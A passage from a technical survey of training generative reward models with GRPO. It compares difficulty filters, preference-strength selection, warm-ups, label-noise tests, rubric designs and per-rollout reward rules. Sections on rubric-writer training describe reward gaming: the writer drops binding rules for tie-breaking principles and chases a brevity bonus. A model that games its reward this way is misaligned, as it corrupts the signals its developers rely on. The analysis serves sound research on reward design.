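PaTaRM's limits are uneven by this formula. Success rates of 1/8 and 7/8 both give a mixed group 66% of the time, but the filter keeps pairs at 1/8 and drops those at 7/8. One possible justification is that pairs get easier as the model improves, so a pair at 7/8 would soon be too easy for the model to learn from, while one at 1/8 would move towards 1/2.

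Mixed groups may also differ in how much training signal they provide. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) measures this signal by the number of possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect output. A group of eight has 16 such pairs when four outputs are correct but only 7 when one is, so this measure favours success rates near one half. GRPO removes this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. *ThinkPrior* proves that the squared advantages then have the same sum in both groups.

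When only one output is correct, however, it receives most of that total. Its advantage is $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, and each of the seven others gets −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that an output that is correct by luck gets the same large advantage as one that is correct through good reasoning.

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so luck matters more in judging than in mathematics. If a model judges a pair correctly only once in eight attempts, it usually prefers the rejected answer, or gives ties if it scores the answers separately. The pair may be hard, or its label may be wrong. Dropping pairs that the model never judges correctly probably removes many wrong labels, but some will remain among the pairs judged correctly once or twice.

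The filter is also imprecise. Eight judgments give only a rough estimate of a pair's difficulty, so a pair that the model judges correctly 90% of the time still has a 19% chance of passing. The estimate also comes from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whereas PaTaRM trains the newer Qwen3, which may misjudge different pairs. The filter still requires about 587,000 judgments before training starts.

### Selecting pairs by preference strength

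Song and colleagues select pairs for IRPM by how strongly annotators said they preferred one answer. The pairs come from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which contains 40,476 pairs, each labelled by three to five people. Annotators could call either answer slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), but could not declare a tie. NVIDIA, which built the dataset, kept the three closest labels for each pair and discarded the pair if even these differed by more than two points. It then averaged the three labels and rounded the result. Some pairs received a strength of 0 because annotators slightly preferred opposite answers, and NVIDIA left these out when training its own reward models.

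Song and colleagues drop pairs with strength 1 as well as 0, and also inputs longer than 3,072 tokens. About half of the dataset remains. They also use the strength to set a margin $\delta$ in the reward:

$$\delta = \text{strength} - 2$$

The margin is 0 for "better" and 1 for "much better". If the rejected answer's average score is 5, a rollout that scores the chosen answer 5.8 earns the reward in a "better" pair. In a "much better" pair it doesn't, because the score would have to be above 6.

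They tested both steps on Qwen3-8B:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 75.3 | 66.0 | 70.7 |
| Strong preferences, no margin | 77.5 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Strong preferences, with margin | 77.9 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

Training on fewer pairs raised the average by 2.2 points. Song and colleagues suggest that weak preferences add noise. But part of the gain may come from removing the pairs with strength 0, which have no meaningful chosen answer. A run that removed only those pairs would show how much harm slight preferences do.

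The evidence for the margin is weaker. The margin added 1.1 points on average, mostly through a gain of 1.7 points on JudgeBench, or about six of its 350 pairs. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Selecting by strength also changes the mix of languages. Labels for the multilingual part of the dataset cluster around 0, while those for the other parts cluster around −2 and 2, so the filter removes a larger share of the multilingual pairs. These pairs can be valuable. In NVIDIA's experiments, a scalar model trained only on the multilingual part scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on its hard cases, while one trained on the rest scored 79.9% and 71.1%.

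NVIDIA keeps slight preferences when training its scalar models but gives them less weight. It multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by the preference strength, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, earlier work found that this weighting works better than both the plain loss and a loss with a margin.

Applying the same weighting to GRPO's rewards would have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. A margin still has an effect because it changes which rollouts earn the reward. To weight pairs under GRPO, a developer would have to apply the weight after computing the advantages.

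### What the warm-up does

A warm-up before reinforcement learning can teach a model to evaluate answers in a fixed format. Chen and colleagues also use it to teach reasoning. They give a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3, a labeled pair and ask it to explain why the chosen answer is better. They train their pairwise judge to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations, then train it with GRPO. They report that reinforcement learning alone did not fully bring out the model's ability to reason. They skip the warm-up for starting models that have already learned to reason.

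PaTaRM's warm-up uses pairs left over from the difficulty filter. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluated and scored the answers, and Jian and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen answer scored more than two points higher than the rejected one. The examples are therefore mostly clear cases. Of 6,709 pairs from a safety dataset, for example, 4,098 went into the warm-up and only 823 into reinforcement learning. In total, the warm-up has 17,817 pairs, which give the model about 35,600 single evaluations to imitate. A later section considers whether these machine-written scores amount to absolute ratings.

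Jian and colleagues describe the warm-up as a way to teach format and keep it gentle, with one pass through the data and a low learning rate. Their results before and after each stage show accuracy in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | After warm-up | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, RewardBench | 78.1 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| 8B, RM-Bench | 71.0 | 66.4 | 78.7 |
| 8B, RM-Bench hard cases | 62.8 | 52.7 | 74.7 |
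| 14B, RewardBench | 81.9 | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| 14B, RM-Bench | 73.2 | 67.2 | 80.3 |
| 14B, RM-Bench hard cases | 64.9 | 54.5 | 73.0 |

Reinforcement learning clearly produced the improvement. At 8B, it raised the RewardBench score by 6.0 points and the RM-Bench score by 12.3. The RM-Bench score had dropped by 4.6 points after the warm-up, so the net gain over the untrained model was 7.7 points.

The drop was largest on hard cases and on reasoning, where the 8B model's RewardBench accuracy fell from 83.2% to 75.7%. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.1%. Imitating an older model's evaluations may have displaced some of Qwen3's own reasoning. The prompts may also explain part of the drop, because the untrained model received a simpler prompt without PaTaRM's scoring criteria.

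These results don't show whether the warm-up helped the final model, because they don't include a run that went straight to reinforcement learning. The closest substitute is IRPM, which also starts from Qwen3-8B but has no warm-up. It reached 85.7% on RewardBench and 77.9% on RM-Bench, close to PaTaRM's results, so a model can reach this level without a warm-up. The scores don't show which recipe is better, because the two use different data and prompts, and Song and colleagues count a tie as half correct.

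A starting model without prior training in reasoning can also be trained directly with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA could not build a generative reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but *J1* trained the same model this way. Its smaller pointwise model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, improved from 46.3% to 57.7% on JudgeBench.

The choice of starting model can matter more than the training. In Song and colleagues' experiments, reward training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over four benchmarks from 40.1% to 64.8%, but Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% before any reward training.

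### Training on flipped labels

To test how much wrong labels matter, Jian and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected pairs, then retrained PaTaRM and a scalar Bradley–Terry model on the altered data. With 10 to 20% of labels flipped, PaTaRM's best RewardBench score was higher than with clean labels, while the scalar model's best score fell steadily.

Some tolerance is what GRPO's arithmetic predicts. Take a simple reward of 1 for a rollout on the correct side of the opposite-side mean and 0 for any other. Flipping the label turns every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If a fraction $q$ of labels is flipped, the average advantage becomes

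$$\bar{A}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2q)\,A_{\text{clean}}$$

With 20% of labels flipped, training still pushes the model in the right direction on average, but at 60% of its normal strength. With 50% flipped, the average push is zero.

The formula doesn't explain why noise would improve the best score. Jian and colleagues suggest that a little noise stops the model from relying on superficial patterns. Chance is a simpler explanation, since they compare the best checkpoints of different runs, and the best of several scores depends partly on luck. A standard pairwise judge that they trained as a control showed a similar effect, although the difference was tiny:

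| Labels flipped | Start | Step 32 | Step 64 | Step 128 | Step 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.41 | 83.39 | 86.15 | 87.16 | 86.54 |
| 20% | 81.41 | 82.45 | 84.03 | 86.63 | 87.23 |
| 50% | 81.41 | 53.02 | 51.73 | 49.89 | 49.86 |

The judge's best score was 87.23% when trained with 20% noise and 87.16% without. At step 64, the judge trained with noise was two points behind, so the noise mainly slowed its learning.

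Jian and colleagues report that with 50% noise, both the scalar model and the pairwise judge fell to about chance, while PaTaRM's accuracy dropped at first and then partly recovered. They attribute this to PaTaRM's reward, which averages over many rollouts and so works like a vote. They say this also lets the model preserve rankings it learned in the warm-up.

If half of the labels are flipped at random, A is labeled as the chosen answer half the time, whether A or B is better, so averaging the labels can't reveal which answer is better. Any accuracy above 50% must therefore come from the starting model, including what it learned in the warm-up. The experiment shows how well training preserves existing knowledge, but not that the model learns from such labels.

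Random labels can even strengthen the starting model's existing preferences, which may explain the recovery. Suppose answer A gets scores of 8 and 6 in two rollouts, while answer B averages 5. One version of PaTaRM's reward increases with the margin between the two answers' scores. If A is labeled as chosen, the rollout that scored it 8 gets a larger reward than the one that scored it 6, and training makes high scores for A more likely. If B is labeled as chosen, both rollouts get no reward, and the group has no effect. On average, training then raises A's score because the model already preferred A.

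The scalar model is a poor control at this noise level because the layer that produces its score starts untrained. It has no ranking ability to lose, and uninformative labels can't teach it any. The pairwise judge is a better control because it started at 81.41% and lost all of its ranking ability. This shows that writing an evaluation is not enough to protect a model from random labels.

It doesn't show that PaTaRM's reward provides the protection, because the two models also differ in format. A pairwise judge can end up always naming the first answer, which gives about 50% accuracy if the order is random. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, so it can't fail this way. Testing whether the reward or the format provides the protection would require training pointwise models with different rewards on the same flipped labels.

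Tolerance of 10 to 20% noise is the more useful result for a developer, since training on random labels has no benefit. But real labelling errors are seldom random. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, their mistakes consistently favour length, and the model learns to reward it instead of averaging the mistakes out.

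## Writing the criteria that answers are scored against

A preference label doesn't show why the chosen answer is better, so a reward model can learn to reward length or politeness instead of quality. A rubric, the list of criteria the model uses to score an answer, narrows what should count. Developers can use the same criteria for every prompt or have a language model write new ones after reading the prompt, one answer or both answers. The table shows the main designs, with an invented criterion for the question about ice.

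| Design | What the writer of the criteria has read | Possible criterion for "Why does ice float?" | Same criteria for both answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric for everything | No particular prompt | The answer is accurate and helpful | Yes |
| Fixed rubric per domain, plus new criteria during scoring | The prompt and one answer | The explanation is detailed | Only the fixed part |
| One rubric per prompt | The prompt | The answer gives a physical cause | Yes |
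| Rubric from a contrast | The prompt and both answers | The answer doesn't name cold as the cause | Yes |

### One rubric for everything

The simplest rubric is a sentence in the scoring prompt. Jian and colleagues test untrained models with a prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria for a rating from 1 to 10. IRPM also uses one prompt for everything, with a scale from 0 to 10.

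Using one general rubric for every prompt takes no extra computation, and every answer is scored against the same wording. But the wording is so general that the model has to work out what it means for each prompt. For example, depth is good in an essay about ice but bad when the user wanted a one-sentence answer. Reward training may teach the model to interpret the rubric well. The criteria it applies would then still be specific to the prompt, but they would appear only in the evaluation, if at all.

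*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* presents DeepSeek-GRM, a forerunner of the more specific designs. The model writes principles for the given prompt and answers before it evaluates the answers.

### Fixed criteria plus new ones for each answer

PaTaRM has fixed criteria for each of five domains. For example, chat answers must be useful, while mathematics and code answers must be correct and logical. Each criterion comes with a description of what earns each score. A chat answer gets 8 to 10 for usefulness if it answers the question fully and accurately and adds helpful detail, and 0 to 2 if it is off-topic or badly incomplete.

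While scoring, the model writes one to three further criteria, scores the answer on all of them, and gives a final score. Jian and colleagues let the model decide how much each criterion counts, citing earlier work in which this performed better than explicit weights.

Because the model writes its criteria after reading an answer, two answers to the same prompt can face different ones. Jian and colleagues print an example in which a user wants a very easy way to clean a showerhead. The chosen answer describes soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and the rejected answer suggests scrubbing it with a brush. The 14-billion-parameter PaTaRM scored them separately:

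| Criterion | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (fixed) | 9 | 6 |
| Simplicity and accessibility | 8 | 7 |
| Safety and precautions | 7 | 2 |
| Comprehensiveness | Not scored | 4 |
| Plain average | 8.0 | 4.75 |
| Final score | 8.3 | 4.8 |

The rejected answer lost points for offering no alternative methods or maintenance tips, but the chosen answer was not scored on that criterion. The criterion is also questionable, since the user had asked for one easy method.

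In this case, the extra criterion did not affect the ranking. The chosen answer would have averaged 6.0 even with a 0 for comprehensiveness, and the criterion lowered the rejected answer's average only from 5.0 to 4.75.

The weights also changed, with a slightly larger effect. The rejected answer's score of 4.8 is the plain average of its four scores, rounded up. The chosen answer's 8.3 is higher than its plain average and fits a weight of one half for usefulness and one quarter for each of the other criteria. If usefulness had also counted for half of the rejected answer's score, that score would have been about 5.2.

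Differences this small don't matter when two answers are 3.5 points apart, but they can decide the order of two similar answers. Suppose two equally good answers each deserve 8 for usefulness, 7 for simplicity and 6 for safety, which averages 7. If the model adds comprehensiveness as a criterion for only one of them and gives it a 3, that answer's average drops to 6. A policy trained with GRPO would learn from this score difference even though the answers are equally good.

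Averaging several judgment rollouts reduces this error if the choice of criteria varies at random. It doesn't help if the model regularly adds a completeness criterion when it judges short answers, because most rollouts then put those answers at the same disadvantage.

Jian and colleagues also gave PaTaRM both showerhead answers at once, so that it scored them on shared criteria. The totals were 8.8 and 5.4, almost the same gap as before. This time the model wrote down its weights, 0.6 for usefulness and 0.1 for each of three other criteria. Weights that a model makes up while scoring are unreliable even when it writes them down. These add up to only 0.9, so a perfect answer would have scored 9 out of 10.

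### One rubric for each prompt

Writing the rubric from the prompt alone means that all answers to that prompt are scored against the same criteria. One model, the rubric writer, reads the prompt and lists the criteria. Another, the scorer, applies the list to each answer separately. The rubric writer runs only once per prompt, however many answers the policy generates.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, train both models from Qwen3-8B. Their rubrics contain hard rules, which are mandatory requirements, and principles, which describe general qualities. The score is a weighted average:

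$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_k$ is 3 for a hard rule and 1 for a principle. In practice, Jiang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no value with a finer one to reduce ties, as a later section explains.

With these weights, several principles can outweigh a hard rule. If a rubric has one hard rule and four principles, an answer that breaks the rule but meets every principle scores 4/7, or 0.57. An answer that meets only the rule scores 3/7, or 0.43.

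Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rule this out in their system, ReVeR, which uses two 4-billion-parameter models. Hard rules score 0 or 1, principles score from 0 to 100, and the total is

$$S = \sum_{i \in \text{hard rules}} s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{101\,|P|} \sum_{j \in \text{principles}} s_j$$

where $|P|$ is the number of principles. All principles together add at most 100/101, slightly less than one hard rule. They therefore only decide between answers that meet the same number of hard rules.

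The total also depends on how many hard rules the writer lists. A perfect answer scores 1.99 under a rubric with one hard rule and one or more principles, but 5.99 with five hard rules. This doesn't affect comparisons between answers to one prompt, but it would distort a fixed threshold applied across prompts. When Liu and Wang need a common range, they divide by the highest possible score. Even then, per-prompt rubrics don't make scores comparable across prompts, because a 0.8 under a demanding rubric can be better work than a 0.9 under an easy one.

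Before listing criteria, ReVeR's writer reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, and how an answer could look relevant but still fail. Its instructions are to keep a criterion only if it follows from the task and substantially different good answers could meet it.

The rubric-writing model learned this from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote a rubric from each prompt and then scored the two answers in separate runs. Liu and Wang used the preference labels only afterwards, to discard pairs in which the chosen answer did not score higher. They kept 30,310 of 41,388 pairs. In about three quarters of the discarded pairs, the stronger model had scored the rejected answer higher, either because the label was wrong or because the model judged the answers poorly.

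A shared rubric makes answers comparable, but any mistake in it is applied to every answer. Liu and Wang describe a case from Rubric-ARM (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*), a pairwise predecessor of Rubric-ARROW. A user asked what the savings would be for "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. Rubric-ARM's hard rule was to multiply the annual amount by the number of years, although the user had not mentioned an annual amount.

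One answer asked for the missing interest rate. The other assumed 3% and miscalculated the result as $336,961 instead of $291,272. The expert preferred the answer that asked for the rate, but Rubric-ARM's judge chose the other answer in every repeat because only that answer gave a number. ReVeR's rubric required an answer to ask for the missing information or state its assumptions, and to calculate correctly. ReVeR preferred the same answer as the expert.

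A scorer can choose the wrong answer even with correct criteria if it applies them badly. For another prompt, ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both wrote the rule that the letter p must appear at least 15 times. The letter appeared 16 times in one answer and 13 in the other. ReVeR's scorer counted with a short Python program and chose correctly, while Rubric-ARM's judge estimated the counts by reading and chose the wrong answer.

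### Criteria from the difference between two answers

A labelled pair contains evidence about what matters in an answer to its prompt. A language model can read both answers and write criteria that explain the preference. The public dataset OpenRubrics contains rubrics made this way. Developers use them to train smaller models to predict the criteria from the prompt alone.

Rubric-ARROW's rubric writer reads only the prompt, but its warm-up uses these rubrics, so the writer has learned from contrasts between answers. Liu and Wang therefore don't count its criteria as derived from the task.

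Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, compare the two answers in steps. A large model first analyses each answer on the dimensions relevant to the prompt and must quote the text that supports each finding. It then condenses the differences into a short rubric. A model judges the pair again using this rubric, and they keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the preference label. They train a smaller model on about 3,000 examples to write the rubrics.

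In one example from CDRRM, a user asked for an executive summary of a company's website. The chosen answer was a short paragraph, and the rejected one was a long, heavily formatted report that broke off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B picked the report as more comprehensive. With CDRRM's rubric, which required a complete summary without unrequested headings or bullet points, it picked the paragraph.

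Both rules describe faults of the rejected answer, so a third answer that was complete, plain and entirely false would satisfy both rules. Liu and Wang warn more generally that criteria drawn from observed answers can miss requirements that all those answers meet or all of them fail. This matters in policy training because the policy keeps producing answers with new faults.

CDRRM also cannot score an answer in isolation, because its criteria writer still takes both answers as input after training and its judge compares them directly.

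Contrasts can also produce a fixed rubric. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), on image generation and editing, has a model write five explanations for each labelled preference. The model revises or discards any explanation that fails to reproduce the label, then merges the rest into a single rubric for the task. The judge uses this rubric for every later prompt. Merging should remove many criteria that fit only one pair.

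### Training the rubric writer on preferences

A rubric writer can also learn by trial and error, without anyone labelling rubrics as good or bad. For each labelled pair, it writes several rubrics from the prompt, and a frozen scorer applies each one to both answers. A rubric earns a reward if the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one, and GRPO makes rewarded rubrics more likely.

Jiang and colleagues write the reward for a rubric $\rho$ as

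$$R(\rho) = \mathbb{1}\big[s(y_c;\rho) > s(y_r;\rho)\big] - \lambda\,\Omega(\rho)$$

The first term is 1 if the chosen answer $y_c$ outscores the rejected answer $y_r$, and 0 otherwise. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes rubrics that are too long or repetitive.

The version they use in practice is simpler. A rubric that ranks the pair correctly earns 1, and one that produces a tie or the wrong order earns −1. The shortest correct rubric earns 1.1 instead of 1, but only if the correct rubrics for that pair average at least five criteria. This condition keeps the bonus from making short rubrics even shorter. The reward discourages repetition only by favoring fewer criteria, so a writer could also earn the bonus by packing two requirements into one criterion.

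GRPO can amplify this small bonus for brevity. Jiang and colleagues sample six rubrics per pair. Suppose four rank the pair correctly, with one shorter than the rest, and two rank it incorrectly. Under the standard GRPO formula, the shortest gets an advantage of 0.79, the other correct ones 0.68 and the incorrect ones −1.41, so the advantage depends mostly on accuracy. If all six are correct, as can happen on easy pairs, the rewards differ only through the bonus. Dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives the shortest rubric an advantage of 2.24 and the others −0.45, so the writer learns only to be brief on these pairs.

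The bonus still helped overall, raising average accuracy over ten benchmark categories from 72.3% to 73.1%. Removing it hurt most on deliberately tricky chat, where accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Three categories improved slightly without the bonus, all of them tests of instruction following. This may be because shorter rubrics omit some of a prompt's requirements, but accuracy on another instruction-following test fell by 3.0 points without the bonus.

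*CDRRM* reports that most rubrics in existing data had at least seven criteria, and that randomly deleting some of the criteria before training changed accuracy by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. Many criteria are evidently unnecessary for ranking the pairs in such datasets, though some may still matter for answers that those datasets don't contain.

### Alternating between writer and scorer

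A rubric's reward is only as reliable as the scorer that applies it, and the scorer needs good rubrics to learn from. Training the rubric writer and the scorer at the same time would keep changing the task each has to learn, so Jiang and colleagues alternate between them.

They begin with a warm-up that uses rubrics from OpenRubrics and verdicts from GPT-5-mini. Next, they freeze the writer, generate the rubrics for the training pairs once, and train the scorer with a preference-aware reward, which the next section explains. Then they freeze the scorer and train the writer. They repeat this cycle three times, each on a different part of the data.

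Xu and colleagues, who introduced the alternation for a pairwise judge, explain why the judge should be trained first. Suppose an untrained judge ranks a pair correctly 60% of the time with a good rubric and 50% with a useless one, so the useless rubric is rewarded almost as often as the good one. If training raises the judge's accuracy with the good rubric to 90%, the reward distinguishes the two much better. The variance of the good rubric's reward, $p(1-p)$ for a success rate $p$, also falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

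Xu and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the writer's training signal is noisier than the judge's. Their proof assumes that, early in training, the writer's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's.

Reinforcement learning raised Rubric-ARROW's average accuracy from 69.3% after the warm-up to 73.1%. This gain combines the effects of a better writer and a better scorer, so it doesn't show how much the rubrics improved. Jiang and colleagues also prove that training converges within each phase, when one model is trained and the other is frozen. The proof doesn't cover the alternation as a whole, and it doesn't show that the criteria become more sensible to a human reader.

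### When better rankings come from worse rubrics

A reward for correct rankings can favour criteria that have little to do with the task. For the two answers about ice, a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer has at least ten words would earn the full reward, because the better answer has 15 words and the other has six.

Liu and Wang tested for this by measuring a rubric's fidelity to the task separately from its discrimination, which is how often it leads to the correct ranking. They measured fidelity with RubricBench, a benchmark in which experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without relying on the answers. A language model checked which of ReVeR's criteria meant the same as an expert criterion. The F1 score combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers with the share of its criteria that match an expert's.

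They trained ReVeR's writer with reinforcement learning on about 7,100 pairs and kept the same scorer throughout. The results are in per cent:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings, average of 11 benchmark categories | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| F1 against expert rubrics, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| F1 against expert rubrics, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
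| Share of hard rules, chat | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Share of hard rules, instruction following | 66.1 | 52.5 |
| Tied pairs, chat | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Rankings improved slightly while the rubrics became less like the experts'. The treatment of ties explains much of the change. A tie earns no reward, but a random guess earns it half the time. Hard rules often produce ties because both answers may meet them, whereas principles scored from 0 to 100 nearly always separate two answers. The rubric writer can therefore earn more reward by replacing rules with principles, even if those principles are no better than guessing.

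On the instruction-following prompts after reinforcement learning, hard rules correctly ranked 77.1% of the pairs they decided, while principles correctly ranked only 46.5% of theirs. Principles did somewhat better across the full set of benchmarks, where they favoured the preferred answer in 58 to 59% of pairs that tied on hard rules.

The lost criteria included plain requirements of the prompt, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Many of the new ones named general qualities, and words such as "accurately", "practical" and "organized" became more common. If both answers in a training pair are in Spanish, the language requirement doesn't help rank them. But a policy trained with the new rubric could switch to English without losing points.

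The drop in fidelity is better established than the gain in accuracy. Liu and Wang trained each version only once, and the gain shrank from 1.0 point to 0.3 when they averaged five scores per answer. Some of the drop in fidelity may reflect different wording or emphasis, since the expert rubrics are not the only valid ones. For the prompt "how to drink water", the later rubric required a practical method, the expert rubric required an answer that stays on the question, and the checking model didn't count these as a match.

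Fidelity seems to matter most when a prompt contains explicit requirements. On the instruction-following prompts, the later version ranked 37.0% of pairs correctly when its rubric covered none of the expert criteria, 63.6% when it covered two and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat prompts, accuracy was between 45% and 58% at every level of coverage. These are correlations, and prompts with clear requirements may be easier both to write rubrics for and to judge.

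One remedy is to reward the writer for something besides the ranking. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a writer for emotional-support conversations. At each turn, it writes criteria for understanding the user, acknowledging feelings and helping the user move forward, and gives each of these three dimensions a weight. All candidate replies at that turn are scored against the same rubric.

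Part of the writer's reward grows with the gap between the scores of the preferred and dispreferred replies. Another part depends on whether the rubric gives the largest weight to the kind of support that the preferred reply mainly offers. The writer can lose this second part if its rubric ranks the pair correctly for the wrong reason. This check requires labels for the type of support in each preferred reply, and it covers only the order of the weights, not the criteria themselves.

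### How much specific criteria improve the scores

The most direct test for a pointwise model is PaTaRM's comparison of fixed criteria, generated criteria and both together. The figures are RewardBench accuracy in per cent:

| Criteria | Chat | Tricky chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed only | 92.5 | 64.7 | 77.0 | 87.2 | 80.4 |
| Generated only | 88.6 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 81.2 |
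| Both | 90.8 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 81.4 |

Adding generated criteria to the fixed ones raised the average by 1.0 point. The 0.2-point difference between generated criteria alone and the combination is too small to mean much. All three averages are peak values from training runs, which favours unstable runs because a brief high counts as the result. They are also below the finished 8-billion-parameter model's 84.3%, so the set-up probably differed.

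The averages combine larger gains and losses that partly cancel out. Generated criteria alone scored 5.7 points higher than fixed criteria alone on tricky chat and 5.0 higher on safety, but 3.9 lower on ordinary chat and 3.4 lower on reasoning. The fixed chat rubric may explain part of this, because it reserves its highest scores for comprehensive answers with additional detail, and tricky chat contains answers that look impressive but are worse. In mathematics and code, correctness and logic already cover most of what matters, so new criteria have less to add.

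Jian and colleagues also report that accuracy peaked and then declined with generated criteria alone, and peaked early with fixed criteria alone. Combining them may therefore help mainly by making training more stable, which peak values don't measure.

With one general rubric, IRPM came close to PaTaRM's benchmark results at the same model size, so a model can reach this level without criteria written for each prompt. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric.

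Tests with pairwise judges show larger effects. *CDRRM* compares three ways of judging with Qwen3-8B, with results again in per cent. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Rubric from a contrast | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 85.8 |

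A rubric written in one step added 2.6 points, and one based on the detailed contrast added another 6.8. But CDRRM's rubric writer compares the two answers before writing the rubric, so a rule against breaking off mid-sentence, for example, nearly identifies the losing answer. Part of the gain may come from examining the pair twice, which a model can't do when it scores a single answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested prompted models without this advantage. GPT-4.1-Mini wrote each rubric, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged the answers. The rubric raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3% when the judge compared the answers directly. When the judge scored each answer separately, accuracy was only 42.1%, probably because yes-or-no criteria produced many ties. A rubric that helps a pairwise judge can therefore fail in pointwise scoring unless the scoring method also changes.

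*Auto-Rubric as Reward* isolates the rubric's effect more cleanly by adding a rubric to judges without retraining them. Its fixed rubric raised the accuracy of three judges by 1.7 to 6.3 points on four image benchmarks. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on one human preference dataset rose from 67.2% to 70.2%. A rubric can therefore help without being rewritten for every prompt.

The larger gains mostly come from judges without reward training, while the gain in PaTaRM, which trains its scorer, was about one point. This may be because reward training teaches a model much of what a rubric would otherwise have to state. The difference between pairwise and pointwise judging could also explain the gap. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer would have to train the same pointwise model on the same pairs, once with a general prompt and once with a rubric for each prompt.

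## Turning a preference into a reward for each score

A preference label covers two answers together, but GRPO needs a separate reward for every judgment rollout. Suppose the reward model evaluates each of the two answers about ice four times. The chosen answer gets scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8, with a mean of 7. The rejected answer gets 6, 8, 4 and 4, with a mean of 5.5. On average the model already ranks the pair correctly, but the 5 for the chosen answer and the 8 for the rejected one look like mistakes. A good reward should make the evaluations behind those two scores less likely.

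### Rewarding two scores jointly

The pointwise variant of *J1* splits each labelled pair into two separate inputs. For each input, the model reads the prompt and one answer, describes what an ideal answer would look like, compares the answer with it, and gives a score from 0 to 10 with at most one decimal place. The trainer then looks at both scores. If the chosen answer's score $s^c$ is higher than the rejected answer's score $s^r$, both rollouts earn 1, and otherwise both earn 0:

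$$R(s^c, s^r) = \mathbb{1}[s^c > s^r]$$

This rule is complete when each answer has one rollout. But *J1* samples five rollouts per input, and its description does not specify how the trainer matches one answer's rollouts with the other's.

A score's reward depends on which score it is matched with. If the trainer matches the example's scores in the order given, it compares 8 with 6, 7 with 8, 5 with 4, and 8 with 4. The 7 gets no reward because it happens to be matched with an 8, and the 5 gets the full reward because it is matched with a 4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of 0.58 for the 5 and −1.73 for the 7, so the update makes the worse evaluation more likely and the better one less likely.

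If the trainer matches the rollouts at random, the 5 gets a reward and the 7 doesn't in one-sixth of matchings. The reverse happens in five-twelfths, and in the rest the two get the same reward. On average the rule favors the 7, because a 7 beats three of the four rejected scores and a 5 beats two, giving expected rewards of 0.75 and 0.50. But the individual updates are noisier than they need to be. The trainer has already generated all eight evaluations, so it could compare each score with the whole opposite group without further model calls.

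### Comparing each score with the opposite-side mean

PaTaRM removes the matching problem by comparing every rollout with the opposite-side mean. Jian and colleagues define the preference-aware reward for rollout $i$ of the chosen answer and rollout $j$ of the rejected answer as

$$R(s_i^c) = \mathbb{1}[s_i^c > \bar{s}^{\,r}]\; f(s_i^c - \bar{s}^{\,r}), \qquad R(s_j^r) = \mathbb{1}[s_j^r < \bar{s}^{\,c}]\; f(\bar{s}^{\,c} - s_j^r)$$

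where $\bar{s}^{\,c}$ and $\bar{s}^{\,r}$ are the mean scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A rollout on the wrong side of the opposite mean earns nothing. A rollout on the right side earns an amount $f$ that can depend on the margin. Jian and colleagues test two versions of $f$:

- **Graded:** 1.2 for a margin of up to 2, and 1.4 for a larger one.
- **Constant:** 1.3 for any positive margin.

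In the example, the chosen scores of 8, 7, 5 and 8 have margins of 2.5, 1.5, −0.5 and 2.5 over the rejected mean of 5.5, so their graded rewards are 1.4, 1.2, 0 and 1.4. Subtracting the rejected scores of 6, 8, 4 and 4 from the chosen mean of 7 gives margins of 1, −1, 3 and 3, so their rewards are 1.2, 0, 1.4 and 1.4. Only the two suspicious scores, the chosen 5 and the rejected 8, receive a reward of 0.

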